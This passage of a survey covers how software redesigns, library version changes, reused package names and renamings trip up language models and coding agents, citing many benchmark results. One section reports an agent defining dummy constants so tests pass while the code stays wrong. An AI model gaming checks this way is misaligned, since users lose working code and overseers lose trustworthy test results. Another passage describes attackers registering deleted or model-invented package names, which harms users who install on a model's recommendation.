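| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
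| Design 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design raised the agent's score on that design by one point but lowered its score on the modern one by nine, because it had learned habits that no longer worked. Training on five designs improved its score even on the sixth, which it had not seen, though that training also included about five times as many examples. All of these models are small, and the designs differ far more than successive releases of an app usually do.

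Updates can also make software easier for agents. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave two models the same 255 tasks in four real releases of six desktop applications. Both models did better in the newest release of each application than in the oldest. Claude Haiku 4.5's score in the mapping program QGIS rose from 33 to 65 percent. One reason is that newer releases can do in one operation what used to take many. To draw a map with fixed-width intervals in the old release, the agent had to construct eleven ranges by hand, and it failed after 33 turns. In the new release, it only had to set the interval width, and it finished in 11 turns.

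The agents in this experiment used the applications' APIs, so the results don't show what happens when a button moves. They do suggest that some changes are worth the disruption, which qualifies the advice in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that designers should keep layouts stable.

### What looking at the screen can correct

An agent that sees the screen after each step doesn't need to know the whole path in advance. If "Security" is missing from the settings menu, it can try "Privacy" instead. Suppose it finds a way around a changed step with probability r. The chance of completing the path becomes

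P(success) = (1 − p(1 − r))ᵏ

With p at 5 percent, k at six and r at 80 percent, this is about 94 percent. For an assistant that gives all its directions from memory, without feedback, it is about 74 percent. This second assistant can narrow the gap if the user sends a screenshot or names the version, but until then it can't tell that a step has failed.

An agent can also keep what it learns from a failure. In *ScienceCUA*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) had agents turn the manuals of six scientific applications into reusable instructions, although the manuals did not always match the installed versions. These instructions raised success rates by up to 7.23 percentage points. The system then tried practice tasks, revised instructions that had failed, and kept a revision only if it worked in a fresh session. This increased the total gain to as much as 17.12 points. Some of the improvement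 came from filling gaps in the manuals, so it doesn't measure the effect of version differences alone.

Agents don't always check for changes, even when they can. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports an experiment with software tools whose input fields had changed. Agents that had never used a tool looked up its documentation in every run when they could find the fields nowhere else, and in 70 percent of runs when a number's meaning had changed. At most 6 percent of agents that had used the tool before looked it up. They copied their earlier call instead, though those that read back the result recovered.

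When a button's function changes but its label stays the same, an agent has no warning, much as with a reused name. The agent may discover the change only by checking what the button did, which is too late if the action can't be undone.

A vendor can avoid much of this by building the assistant into the application. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes an assistant that uses a catalogue of the application's features. When a user asks about a setting, it names the control and offers to open the right panel and highlight the control, so the user doesn't have to follow a menu path. It can also change the setting, but only after the user confirms.

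## Library functions and packages that keep their names, 2024 to 2026

Programs also rely on names whose meaning can change. To pick a random element from a list, a programmer usually calls a function from a *library*, a collection of ready-made code that its maintainers publish in numbered versions. Many maintainers follow semantic versioning, which numbers each version in three parts, as in 4.17.21. They raise the last number for fixes (a patch release), the middle for additions that don't break existing programs (a minor release), and the first for changes that may (a major release).

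Maintainers don't always keep to this. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Maven Central, the main collection of Java libraries, that found breaking changes in 35.7 percent of minor releases and 23.8 percent of patch releases. A later study found that such changes would break only about 8 percent of the programs it sampled.

The meaning of a library function's name, like that of a menu path, depends more on the version than on the date, so its referent is ref(n, v), where n is the name and v is the version. Even two projects on the same computer can use different versions.

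Before removing a function, maintainers usually *deprecate* it. The function still works, but a notice directs people to a replacement. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated `torch.gels()` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq()`, which it deprecated in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. This is close to renaming, but the last function takes its two main arguments in the opposite order, so a model that updates only the name will get the call wrong.

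### The same call with a different result

A *behavioural breaking change* alters what a function does without changing its name or the form of the call. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lodash, a JavaScript library. In version 3.10.1, calling `_.sample()` with a list and a count of 3 returns three random elements. In version 4.17.21, the same call ignores the count and returns one element. A new function, `_.sampleSize()`, returns the requested number of elements.

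JavaScript doesn't check how many arguments a call has, so the call runs without an error in both versions and problems appear only later. When hubot-coffeepoll, a chat plugin for coffee-shop polls, moved to the new version, it received a single object where it expected a list, and stored an empty list of candidate venues. Six of its tests failed, with error messages that named the test file but not lodash.

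The web framework Remix changed similarly, but on a larger scale. Up to version 2, it used React, a popular library for building interfaces. Its developers continued that design under the name React Router 7, released in late 2024, and in May 2025 they announced that Remix 3 would be a new framework without React. As a result, a tutorial for Remix 2 is now a better guide to React Router 7 than to Remix 3.

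### Early measurements

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models choose outdated functions. The researchers collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, and found 28,125 pieces of real code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, continue it. Only 9 to 23 percent of the models' completions used either function of the pair, and of these, 25 to 38 percent used the deprecated one.

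The surrounding code made a large difference. The models chose the deprecated function in 70 to 90 percent of completions when the original code used it, but in only 9 to 18 percent when the original used the replacement. They were largely continuing in the style of the surrounding code, much as an entity linker relies on the words around a name. In old code, the deprecated function may even be the right choice, since the project may use a version that lacks the replacement, but the experiment counts the call as deprecated either way.

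An obvious remedy is to tell the model which version the project uses. *VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has two tasks built around this, with data from more than 300 Python libraries. In version-specific completion, a model fills a gap in a piece of code, given the library's name and version and a description of what the code should do. In version-aware migration, it rewrites code from one version to work with another.

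Stating the library version hardly helped GPT-4o fill in missing names, but including the import lines, which show what the code takes from each library, helped much more. With the import lines, GPT-4o was correct 71.2 percent of the time when given the version and 71.0 percent when not. Without them, the figures were 52.8 and 49.7 percent. When GPT-4o migrated code between versions, its code passed an automatic comparison with a reference answer in 13 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the kind of version change. The comparison did not run the code, so it could reject a correct solution written differently.

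Newer models have the same weakness when they work from memory. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separated *stable* functions, whose form stayed the same in every version, from *evolving* ones, which maintainers had added, removed or altered. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the evolving functions. The models did worst on evolving functions in the newest releases, and the researchers found that closeness to the models' knowledge cutoffs did not explain this.

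Adding a line with the required version did not measurably improve accuracy for any family of models, while adding documentation raised it by 10 to 20 points. However, the documentation described the function with its name removed, so much of the gain may come from learning which function the programmer wanted rather than how it worked in that version.

The wrong answers were mostly real functions from the same library. Some calls also used parameters that were correct for another version, errors that Cipollone and colleagues call *anachronistic*. The models could not use tools or reason before answering, so these results measure parametric knowledge, not what a coding agent can achieve with access to a whole project.

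Models also tend to pick old library versions when asked to specify them. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and had them specify library versions. The choices clustered on a few popular releases 9 to 31 months older than each model's cutoff. In 37 to 56 percent of the tasks where a model specified versions, at least one version had a publicly listed security flaw. In most of these cases, the flaw was public before the model's cutoff. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version constraints from an outside source greatly reduced the number of vulnerable choices.

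### What documentation corrects

Knowledge editing could in principle put new facts about a function into a model's weights, but developers usually put documentation in the prompt instead. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such documentation works on 270 real updates to Python libraries: 45 deprecations, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. All came from releases after December 2023, later than the training cutoffs of the 11 models.

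Each model had to write a short example using the updated function. It received either a brief description of the change or that description with the function's full documentation. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether the example reflected the change at least partly. The researchers then ran the examples that did, using the library version that introduced the change.

| Material in the prompt | Examples that took up the change | Share of those that ran |
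|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.64% | 42.55% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |

The last column excludes examples where the code did not use the update. Across all examples, the code used the update and ran in roughly 32 percent of cases with the description alone, and 62 percent with the documentation.

Asking the models to reason first, then check their code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary, raised the share of code that ran, from 66 to about 74 percent. Most of this gain came from the checking.

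Modified functions were the hardest. Even with documentation, only 58 percent of the examples that adopted such a change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what a model has learned. Similar names also caused errors. GPT-4o mini received the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` and still wrote the older `unique`, even when told to check its work.

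Of the examples that adopted the change but still failed to run after self-checking, nearly half failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. Current models should make fewer such errors, since the models tested, including CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, are old and mostly small. The test is also too lenient, because it counts any example that runs as correct. A call to `_.sample()` with a count of 3 runs in lodash 4 and would pass, even though it returns the wrong number of elements.

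### How a project identifies the version

A coding agent that works inside a project rarely has to guess which version of a library the project uses. A file called a manifest lists the libraries the project needs, often with a range of acceptable versions. A *lockfile* records the exact version of each library the installer selected, including libraries that other libraries depend on. That version is the v in ref(n, v). The agent can also read the function's code in the installed copy of the library and run the project's tests to check whether its own code works with that version.

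Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026), in *TimeMachine-bench*, tested how well agents use this evidence. They filtered PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, so that an installer could select only versions released by a chosen date. They took projects whose tests passed with libraries from their own time and replaced those libraries with the versions available on 31 July 2025. At least one test then failed in 36.8 percent of the projects.

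The researchers chose 100 of the failing projects that a person could repair within two hours. They gave the agents the exact library versions and let them run the tests up to ten times. Claude Sonnet 4 got the tests to pass in 99 of the projects, and GPT-5 in 91.

A repair could pass the tests and still be incorrect. One project imported constants that had moved to another part of pysnmp, a library for managing network devices. Claude Sonnet 4 tried several possible locations, then defined dummy constants to remove the import error. The tests passed, but code they didn't cover could now behave wrongly.

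### Major upgrades

Pasiunaite and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Snyk, tested three newer agents on 307 upgrades meant to remove known security flaws from 43 projects. An upgrade passed only if the libraries installed cleanly, a new scan no longer found the targeted flaws, the project built, and every test that had passed before still passed. All three used Claude Sonnet 5.5. One was Snyk's own product, and the other two were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without the results of a Snyk scan.

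| Agent | Minor and patch upgrades passed | Major upgrades passed |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk's Evo Remediation Agent | 96% | 81% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan | 88% | 61% |
| Claude Code alone | 70% | 42% |

Installing the version that Snyk recommended, without changing any code, was enough to pass 25 percent of the major upgrades. The ranking warrants some caution because Snyk designed the benchmark, used its own scanner to determine which flaws remained, and makes the product that came first.

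The 42 percent for Claude Code alone is also a poor measure of how well it adapts code. If the security scan is not counted, all three agents kept the project installing, building and passing its tests in 93 or 94 percent of upgrades. When used alone, Claude Code failed mainly because it left security flaws in place, often by choosing a version that Snyk's scanner still flagged. It had to work out which version was safe without the scan, and databases of security flaws sometimes conflict on that.

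All three agents failed on twenty-three of the upgrades, mostly moves between major versions of large frameworks such as Spring, which is used to build Java programs. Spring 6, for example, replaced names beginning with `javax` with names beginning with `jakarta`, so programs written for the older version need changes in many places.

*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) tests agents as maintainers of Python packages. An agent receives a list of requirements for a package's next release, writes that release, then builds the following one on its own code. The benchmark covers 155 version changes in nine packages. Given one chance to fix code that would not run, nine combinations of agent and model passed an average of 44.8 percent of the tests for new behaviour. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8 percent.

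These scores can't be compared directly with VulnBump's, because writing a new release is a different job from adapting a project to an existing one. For roughly every four new tests that Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied, it broke one that had passed before. If a maintainer published such a release, each broken test could become an unannounced change for the package's users, so agents may produce behavioural breaking changes as well as repair them.

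### Changes that give no warning

Of the 163 upgrades that failed when Snyk's recommended version was installed without any other change, only 3 failed because changed behaviour broke a test. Tests probably miss many of these changes, so the low count doesn't show that they are rare. Chen and colleagues cite a study of npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, in which behaviour changes made up 68.1 percent of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked. They also cite a study of Java libraries in which documentation mentioned only 27.7 percent of the behavioural incompatibilities found.

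Chen and colleagues collected 100 behavioural breaks that tests had caught in real Python and JavaScript projects. They gave an agent each failing project with the new library already installed. The agent repaired 49.7 percent of the cases with qwen3-coder and 60.0 percent with GLM-4.5-Air, both inexpensive open models.

The documentation and code of the upgraded library were available to the agent, but it opened neither in 61 percent of runs with the first model and 83 percent with the second. In about two thirds of the failed runs, it never identified the function whose behaviour had changed. On the coffee-poll plugin, it kept editing the function that the failing tests pointed to until it ran out of steps.

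The researchers' own method, BBCFixer, runs the failing test with both versions of the library, records every call into the library, and looks for calls that return different values. It ranks these calls to find the most likely cause, then searches the differences between the two versions' source code for lines about the function called. It gives the agent those lines and the old and new return values. This selection is needed because the two versions typically differ by more than 100,000 lines of source code.

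With this evidence, the agent repaired 58.0 percent of the cases with qwen3-coder and 67.3 percent with GLM-4.5-Air. On the coffee-poll plugin, it named `_.sample()` as the cause within five steps. The gains are moderate partly because the evidence identified the right function in only 51 of the 100 cases. The recorder sometimes missed the call, and some changes don't show up in a function's return value. Stronger models might also investigate more on their own, which the experiment didn't test.

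Each of these cases had at least one failing test. Cipollone and colleagues point out that without a failing test, nothing prompts a model to look up the documentation for a familiar function that still runs. The lockfile may correctly list lodash 4.17.21, but that helps only if the agent has learned, or looks up, that `_.sample()` works differently in that version. Running the same inputs through both versions before an upgrade can expose the difference even if the project has no test for it, as long as the inputs trigger the changed behaviour.

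### Names that a stranger can register

On some public package collections, a name can also pass from its original maintainers to a stranger. When an owner deletes a project from PyPI, any other user can claim its name. In September 2024 the security company JFrog reported that someone had taken over the name of the deleted package pingdomv3 and later published suspicious code under it. Anyone who installed the package by name alone could receive the stranger's code.

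The name of an AI model can also come to refer to a different model. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, a model's full name consists of an account name and a model name. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could register the name of a deleted account and publish a different model under the old full name. Some cloud services still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed.

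A language model can make this worse by recommending the name based on old text, written when it still belonged to a trustworthy project. Wang and colleagues, in their study of library versions, also cite research showing that models sometimes invent package names, which an attacker can then register. An invented name never belonged to an earlier project, but the user faces the same risk.

The main defence is to check the file as well as its name. A lockfile can store a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a stranger publishes a different file under the same name, the hash won't match and the installer will refuse it. On Hugging Face, a user can specify an exact saved revision of a model instead of the latest one. Organisations can also keep their own copies of packages and models they have checked, and the sites that host them can stop people from reusing deleted names.

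A hash protects only people who already have the original file or its hash. Someone installing a package for the first time on an assistant's recommendation still needs to check who publishes it now and whether control of the project has changed.

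## Two meanings in one set of weights, 2024 to 2026

A lockfile gives a coding agent the exact version that a function's name belongs to, but a language model's weights hold no such record. The model has to distinguish two things that share a name after a reassignment, and recognize that two names refer to the same thing after a renaming. Researchers have tested both abilities, though mostly with names that were never reassigned.

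### How a model groups mentions

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, examined whether five models (GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral 7B) internally distinguish entities that share a name and recognize one entity under different names. When a model reads a name, each layer produces a vector for it. If the model distinguishes the country of Georgia from the American state, its vectors for the country should lie close together and away from those for the state. If it recognizes that "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team, its vectors for the two names should also lie close together.

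The researchers took about 164,500 sentences that mention 7,877 things. For each thing, they averaged the vectors of its mentions to get a central point. They then assigned every mention to the nearest central point and compared the resulting groups with the truth:

Purity = mentions in a group that refer to its most common thing / all mentions in the group

Inverse purity = mentions of a thing that land in its own group / all mentions of the thing

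Purity and inverse purity resemble precision and recall, and the F1 score combines them as 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity). Suppose there are ten mentions of the country of Georgia, and a system puts eight of them in one group with four mentions of the state. Purity is 8/12, inverse purity is 8/10, and F1 is about 0.73.

Long vectors make this test too easy. Even vectors of 4,096 random numbers scored 0.99, because almost any vectors look separate in so many dimensions. Sakata and colleagues compressed every vector to 20 numbers. Random vectors then scored 0.01, while vectors from Llama 2 7B still scored 0.91, so a small part of the model's internal state is enough to identify what a name refers to. This information was clearest in the early layers, about a fifth of the way through the model.

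Most names in the collection are easy, however. FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.85. The researchers ran separate tests on names with several referents and on things with several names. Averaged over levels of difficulty, each model's best layer scored 0.8 to 0.9 on the first test and 0.66 to 0.8 on the second. Llama 2 7B's scores changed from layer to layer:

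| Layer | One name, several things | One thing, several names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The two columns measure different groupings, so their scores can't be compared. Within the second column, though, names for the same thing group together by layer 8 and then drift apart again. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with this grouping. The drift could matter for a renamed product, because the later layers are closest to the model's output.

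Names for the same thing were hardest to link when they looked very different. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on cases such as the Spanish basketball club Saski Baskonia, which has also gone by Taugrés, the name of a former sponsor. Sakata and colleagues also had the model complete sentences such as "[name] was founded in" for 20 organisations with similar names and 20 with dissimilar ones. On average, 71 percent of its completions agreed across an organisation's names when the names were similar, and 39 percent when they were dissimilar. Some disagreements were small, such as dating the Red Crescent Society to 1934 and the Red Crescent to 1919.

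These scores are probably better than a model would get on a short question. The compression method used the correct labels to find the 20 directions that best separate the things, so the information is there, but the model may not use it. The researchers also fed each sentence in twice and took the vector from the second reading, which could draw on every word of the sentence. A question like "What is Codex?" gives the model almost no context.

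### Knowing a meaning and choosing it

A model can learn both meanings of a name and still pick the wrong one. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) separated knowing a name's meanings from choosing between them, using 49 names that each belong to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Amazon, Ford and Patagonia. They first asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, about each meaning explicitly, as in "Tell me about company Apple", and kept only the names for which every model gave sensible information about both.

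Next they asked each model for a property that fits only one meaning of a name, such as a founding year for Apple the company or a colour for the fruit. They checked which meaning the model chose and ignored whether the year or colour was right. To find out which meaning each model preferred, they asked it to group a list of names by what they had in common.

| Meaning the question called for | Name alone | Name with its type ("company Apple") |
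|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred one | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other one | 74.5% | 85.1% |

With the name alone, the models chose correctly 80 percent of the time on average. Even when explicitly asked about the less preferred meaning, they failed in about 15 percent of cases. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", the model Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation.

The models' preferences followed popularity, much as an entity linker's prior does. The Wikipedia pages for the companies Amazon and Nike are far more popular than those for the other companies with mythical names, and no model gave either name its mythical meaning when the name appeared alone. Boeing the company is only about one and a half times as popular as its founder, yet no model took "Boeing" alone to mean the person. For Disney and Tesla, where the person is more popular, models tended to choose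 the person.

Current models would surely score higher on these 49 names. But every question in this test contained a clue to the intended meaning, such as a founding year, which a fruit doesn't have. A reassigned name can be harder because a question about it may contain no such clue. Both products called Codex have a release date, a maker and a way to get access, so a question about any of these leaves the model with little to go on except its preference for one meaning.

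That preference can be very strong when one of the meanings is an ordinary word. *When a Name Is Not a Name* (2026) tested Bangla personal names that are also common nouns. When the word was used as a name, open models took it for the noun in 62.5 to 100 percent of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in about 16 percent. X, Twitter's new name, poses a similar problem.

Attaching a description to a name helps distinguish its meanings. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a program that builds a database from facts stored in a language model. It prompts the model for facts about one thing, then for facts about the things those facts mention, and so on. Each entry has its own identifier and a short description, and the program includes the description in its prompts. When a new fact mentions a name, a model compares the name with the most similar existing entries to determine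 whether it belongs to one of them. In a run about California, the program distinguished Adobe the software company from adobe the building material and merged five names for the BART rail network.

One of the researchers checked a sample of the decisions and found that all 5 pairs of entries with the same name were rightly separate and 78 percent of 61 merges were correct. Most errors joined things that were related but distinct, such as "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", and the particular god Shamash. Two coding products from one company are therefore more likely to be wrongly merged than the two Adobes. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier and much larger database that reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entries. Of these entries, 131,990 share 41,275 names.

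### One fact under several names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested the other ability in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by asking for the same fact using different names for the same entity. They used Wikipedia redirects, which forward a reader from one name to the article under another, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". Their dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 15,888 questions in which a redirect replaces the article's title without changing the correct answer.

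Researchers tested 13 models, from small research models up to GPT-4o mini. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, Pythia-12B, an open model whose training text is public, output "DJ", but for Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it output "actor". Sometimes only the less official name produced the right answer. For example, the model gave the correct sport for Pepillo II but the wrong one for José García Castro, who is the same man.

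A preliminary test used 14,489 pairs of questions. In 23.7 percent of them, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly. That figure understates the model's inconsistency, because it answered wrongly under both names in nearly half of the pairs. The counts imply that when it answered correctly under the article's title, it failed under the other name about 40 percent of the time.

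In the main experiment, all the models were most consistent with spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop, and least consistent with aliases and abbreviations. Misspellings and other common errors generally fell in between. Initials such as "NYT" were especially hard, while long forms of a name were easier, perhaps because they contain more words that the model can recognise. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

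The aliases include 979 former names, which are the cases closest to renaming, but Nishida and colleagues give no separate score for them. The researchers excluded reused names by removing any redirect that was also the label of something else in Wikidata.

When asked directly whether two names are equivalent, as in "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", Pythia-12B answered yes for 33 percent of the true pairs and no for 71 percent of the false ones. The average of the two is 52 percent, barely better than guessing. A model of this kind may apply facts about one name to another without being able to confirm that the names are equivalent.

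### What frequency implies for a new name

If a model stored facts separately for each name, only text that uses a given name would help it answer questions that use that name. Nishida and colleagues tested this on the ten models with public training text. For each question, they used an entity linker to count how often the text mentions the person or thing under any name (*entity frequency*) and how often it mentions it under the exact name in the question (*surface frequency*).

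The two counts rise and fall together, so the researchers used partial correlations to separate them. With E for the logarithm of entity frequency, S for that of surface frequency and A for accuracy,

ρ(E, A | S) = (ρ_EA − ρ_ES·ρ_SA) / √((1 − ρ_ES²)(1 − ρ_SA²))

Here ρ_EA is the ordinary correlation between E and A, and so on. The result is the correlation that remains between entity frequency and accuracy once surface frequency has explained what it can. Swapping E and S gives the reverse. These are the results for two of the models:

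| Model and names | Entity frequency, given surface frequency | Surface frequency, given entity frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, article titles | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, redirects | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, article titles | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, redirects | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For article titles, only the total number of mentions mattered. For other names, the number of mentions of the exact name mattered too, and for the largest OLMo model it mattered more than the total. So text about a thing under one name seems to help a model answer questions that use another. These correlations are all weak, since even 0.148 accounts for only about 2 percent of the remaining variation.

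This is moderately good news for recently renamed products. The training data of a model trained some months after Azure Active Directory became Entra ID would have included few texts with the new name, but the years of text about the old one should still have helped. How much they help probably depends on whether the names look alike, and "Entra ID" shares no words with "Azure Active Directory". Many of the redirects are surnames or shortened titles that share words with the original, which may explain part of the effect.

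The analysis also leaves out any name that the linker never found in the training text, so it can't show what happens with a name coined after the knowledge cutoff.

Calderon and colleagues also found that models had more trouble when a question reversed the order of two things in the source text, although they recognised the answer equally well in both directions when the question was multiple choice. A model that has read "Azure AD is now Microsoft Entra ID" might therefore recall the new name from the old one more easily than the old from the new.

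### When the older answer wins

After a change, the older answer can also win although the model has learned the newer one. EvolveQA's gap between recognising a current fact and recalling it pointed to this. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* gives the condition a name, *parametric temporal conflict*, and an exact definition. Let q be a question without a date and c a temporal cue, such as "As of 2013". A model has a conflict if

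P(old answer | q) > P(new answer | q)

P(new answer | q, c) ≫ P(old answer | q, c)

The model must favor the outdated answer when the question has no date and the newer answer when it has one. In the experiments, the second condition required only that the newer answer score higher.

The researchers collected 8,746 changes of office holder from Wikidata, dated 2010 to 2024, such as François Hollande succeeding Nicolas Sarkozy as president of France. The changes involved heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each earlier holder had served at least 180 days, long enough to be mentioned in the training text. Four open models scored the earlier and later holders' names as answers. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

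A model that has never learned the newer name can't have a conflict, so the researchers added a *recovery filter*. They kept a case only if the newer name, with the temporal cue, had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token. This threshold is low, at about 5 percent per token, so a three-token name can pass with a total probability of about 1 in 8,000.

| Model | Preferred the older name, all cases | Cases that passed the filter | Conflicts among those |
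|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

Conflicts were more common in the models that had learned more of the newer names. For the three larger models, they were most common among changes from 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had many from 2022 to 2024. A change shortly before the cutoff leaves enough text for the model to learn the new fact but perhaps not enough for that fact to override the old one.

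Conflicts explain only a small part of the outdated preferences. Llama preferred the older name in 54.0 percent of all cases, and the cue reversed this in 7.3 percent. In the rest, the model may not have learned the newer holder, or the cue may have been too weak. The paper's totals imply that the cue also moved Llama the wrong way, from the newer name to the older one, in about 2.8 percent of cases. For the smallest Qwen model, the cue moved 2.4 percent of cases the right way and about 1.9 percent the wrong way, so some of that model's conflicts may be little more than noise.

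### A date in front of the question

Putting "In 2013:" or a similar date before the plain question made the newer name score higher in 61 to 81 percent of conflicts, the recovery rate mentioned earlier. The failures are surprising because the researchers had selected all the conflicts by their response to a similar cue. The instruction "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact" was less effective than a date, working in only 15 to 42 percent of conflicts.

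The benefit nearly vanished when the models wrote their own answers instead of scoring two names. With the date in front, they gave the newer name in 1 to 15 percent of the conflicts in a held-out test set. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding the date lowered the share of newer names from 21 to 15 percent and raised the share of outdated names from 10 to 26 percent. Often the models named nobody, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Base models tend to answer this way, and an assistant would more often give a name. Still, the 61 to 81 percent comes from comparing the probabilities of two names, so a user would not necessarily see the newer one.

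### Copying a state between two runs

The researchers then used *activation patching* to find where in the model the date changes the outcome. They ran the model on the question with the cue and saved its internal state at each layer for the last token of the prompt. Next, they ran it without the cue, replaced the state at one layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the newer name then scored higher, the copied state was enough to change the preference. ROME's developers used a similar technique to look for stored facts, but they first disturbed the states with noise and then restored them.

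Patching at the best layer changed the preference in 72 to 85 percent of the conflicts. Copying states from roughly the first 60 percent of the layers had almost no effect. The best layer was the 24th of 28 in both Qwen models, the 31st of 32 in Mistral and the last in Llama.

This result is weaker evidence of where the preference is located than it may seem. By the last layer, the state at the end of the prompt largely determines the next word, so copying that state amounts to copying the start of the answer. The experiment does show that the date affects the state at the end of the prompt only in the model's late layers.

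A second intervention tested whether one general change to the model's internal state could replace the date in the prompt. The researchers averaged the difference that a cue makes to this state and added a multiple of the resulting vector to runs without a cue. This moved 29 to 62 percent of the conflicts to the newer name. Random vectors of the same length moved 18 to 31 percent, which suggests that many of the preferences were already weak. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* presents the method only as a tool for analysis, because a date in the prompt worked better on every model.

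### Conflicts are hard to find in advance

The researchers made all these corrections on conflicts they had already identified by comparing the old and new answers. A deployed system would have to detect conflicts from the question alone. The researchers trained a simple classifier to do this from the model's internal state and tested it on countries, companies and clubs absent from its training data. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random conflict above a random non-conflict, was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. At the main setting it detected 3 to 23 percent of the conflicts. Using it to decide when to add the vector corrected 3 to 8 percent of them.

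An earlier version had looked better because the same subjects appeared in both its training and its test data. A fixed list of troublesome facts wouldn't solve the problem either, because the models had conflicts over different facts. Of the 1,287 cases in which at least one model had a conflict, only 6 were common to all four.

### From office holders to names

The same test could be used for a renaming, with little change, by asking what Microsoft's sign-in service is called. The older answer is "Azure Active Directory" and the newer one is "Entra ID". The older name appears in far more text, as a long-serving president's does, so a similar conflict seems likely. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with names.

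Reassignment is further from what the researchers tested. The user supplies the name, and the competing answers to "What is Codex?" are two descriptions that can each be worded in countless ways, so comparing the scores of two fixed strings would be less informative. A description also contains many facts. A date might switch a model's answer to the new maker or release date but leave other details from the old product, and the answer would then describe a product that never existed. Questions about office holders can't test for this, because only one fact changes.

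The results also may not hold for questions that put the date after the subject's name, such as "What was Codex in 2022?", because both the cue and the prefix came before the name. The researchers chose each date to fall within the newer holder's term, but an assistant usually has only today's date, which may be well past its training cutoff. That may be one reason adding the current date had so little effect on evolveQA.

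The four models are small, and none could reason before answering, although much larger deployed models show the same default with Vietnam's merged provinces. Reasoning might help, since Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. But those facts had no outdated version that the models could recall instead. A model that starts reasoning from the old meaning of a name may just recall more facts that fit that meaning.

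## Vietnam's redrawn map as a test of current models, 2025 to 2026

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam changed thousands of place names and boundaries. It cut the number of provinces and centrally run cities from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 communes, wards and towns with 3,321. The address "Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City" became "Sài Gòn ward, Ho Chi Minh City".

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Nghị quyết về việc sắp xếp đơn vị hành chính cấp tỉnh* (2025), a resolution passed on 12 June, merged 52 provinces and cities into 23 and left the other 11 unchanged. Each of the 23 took the name of one of the places merged into it, so those names, including "Da Nang", now refer to larger places. The other 29 names no longer refer to any province. Bình Dương, for example, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City.

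Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, built a benchmark from the reform and used it to test 67 models, including several of the strongest now in use. They call all the local units "wards" for short.

### A change with an official answer key

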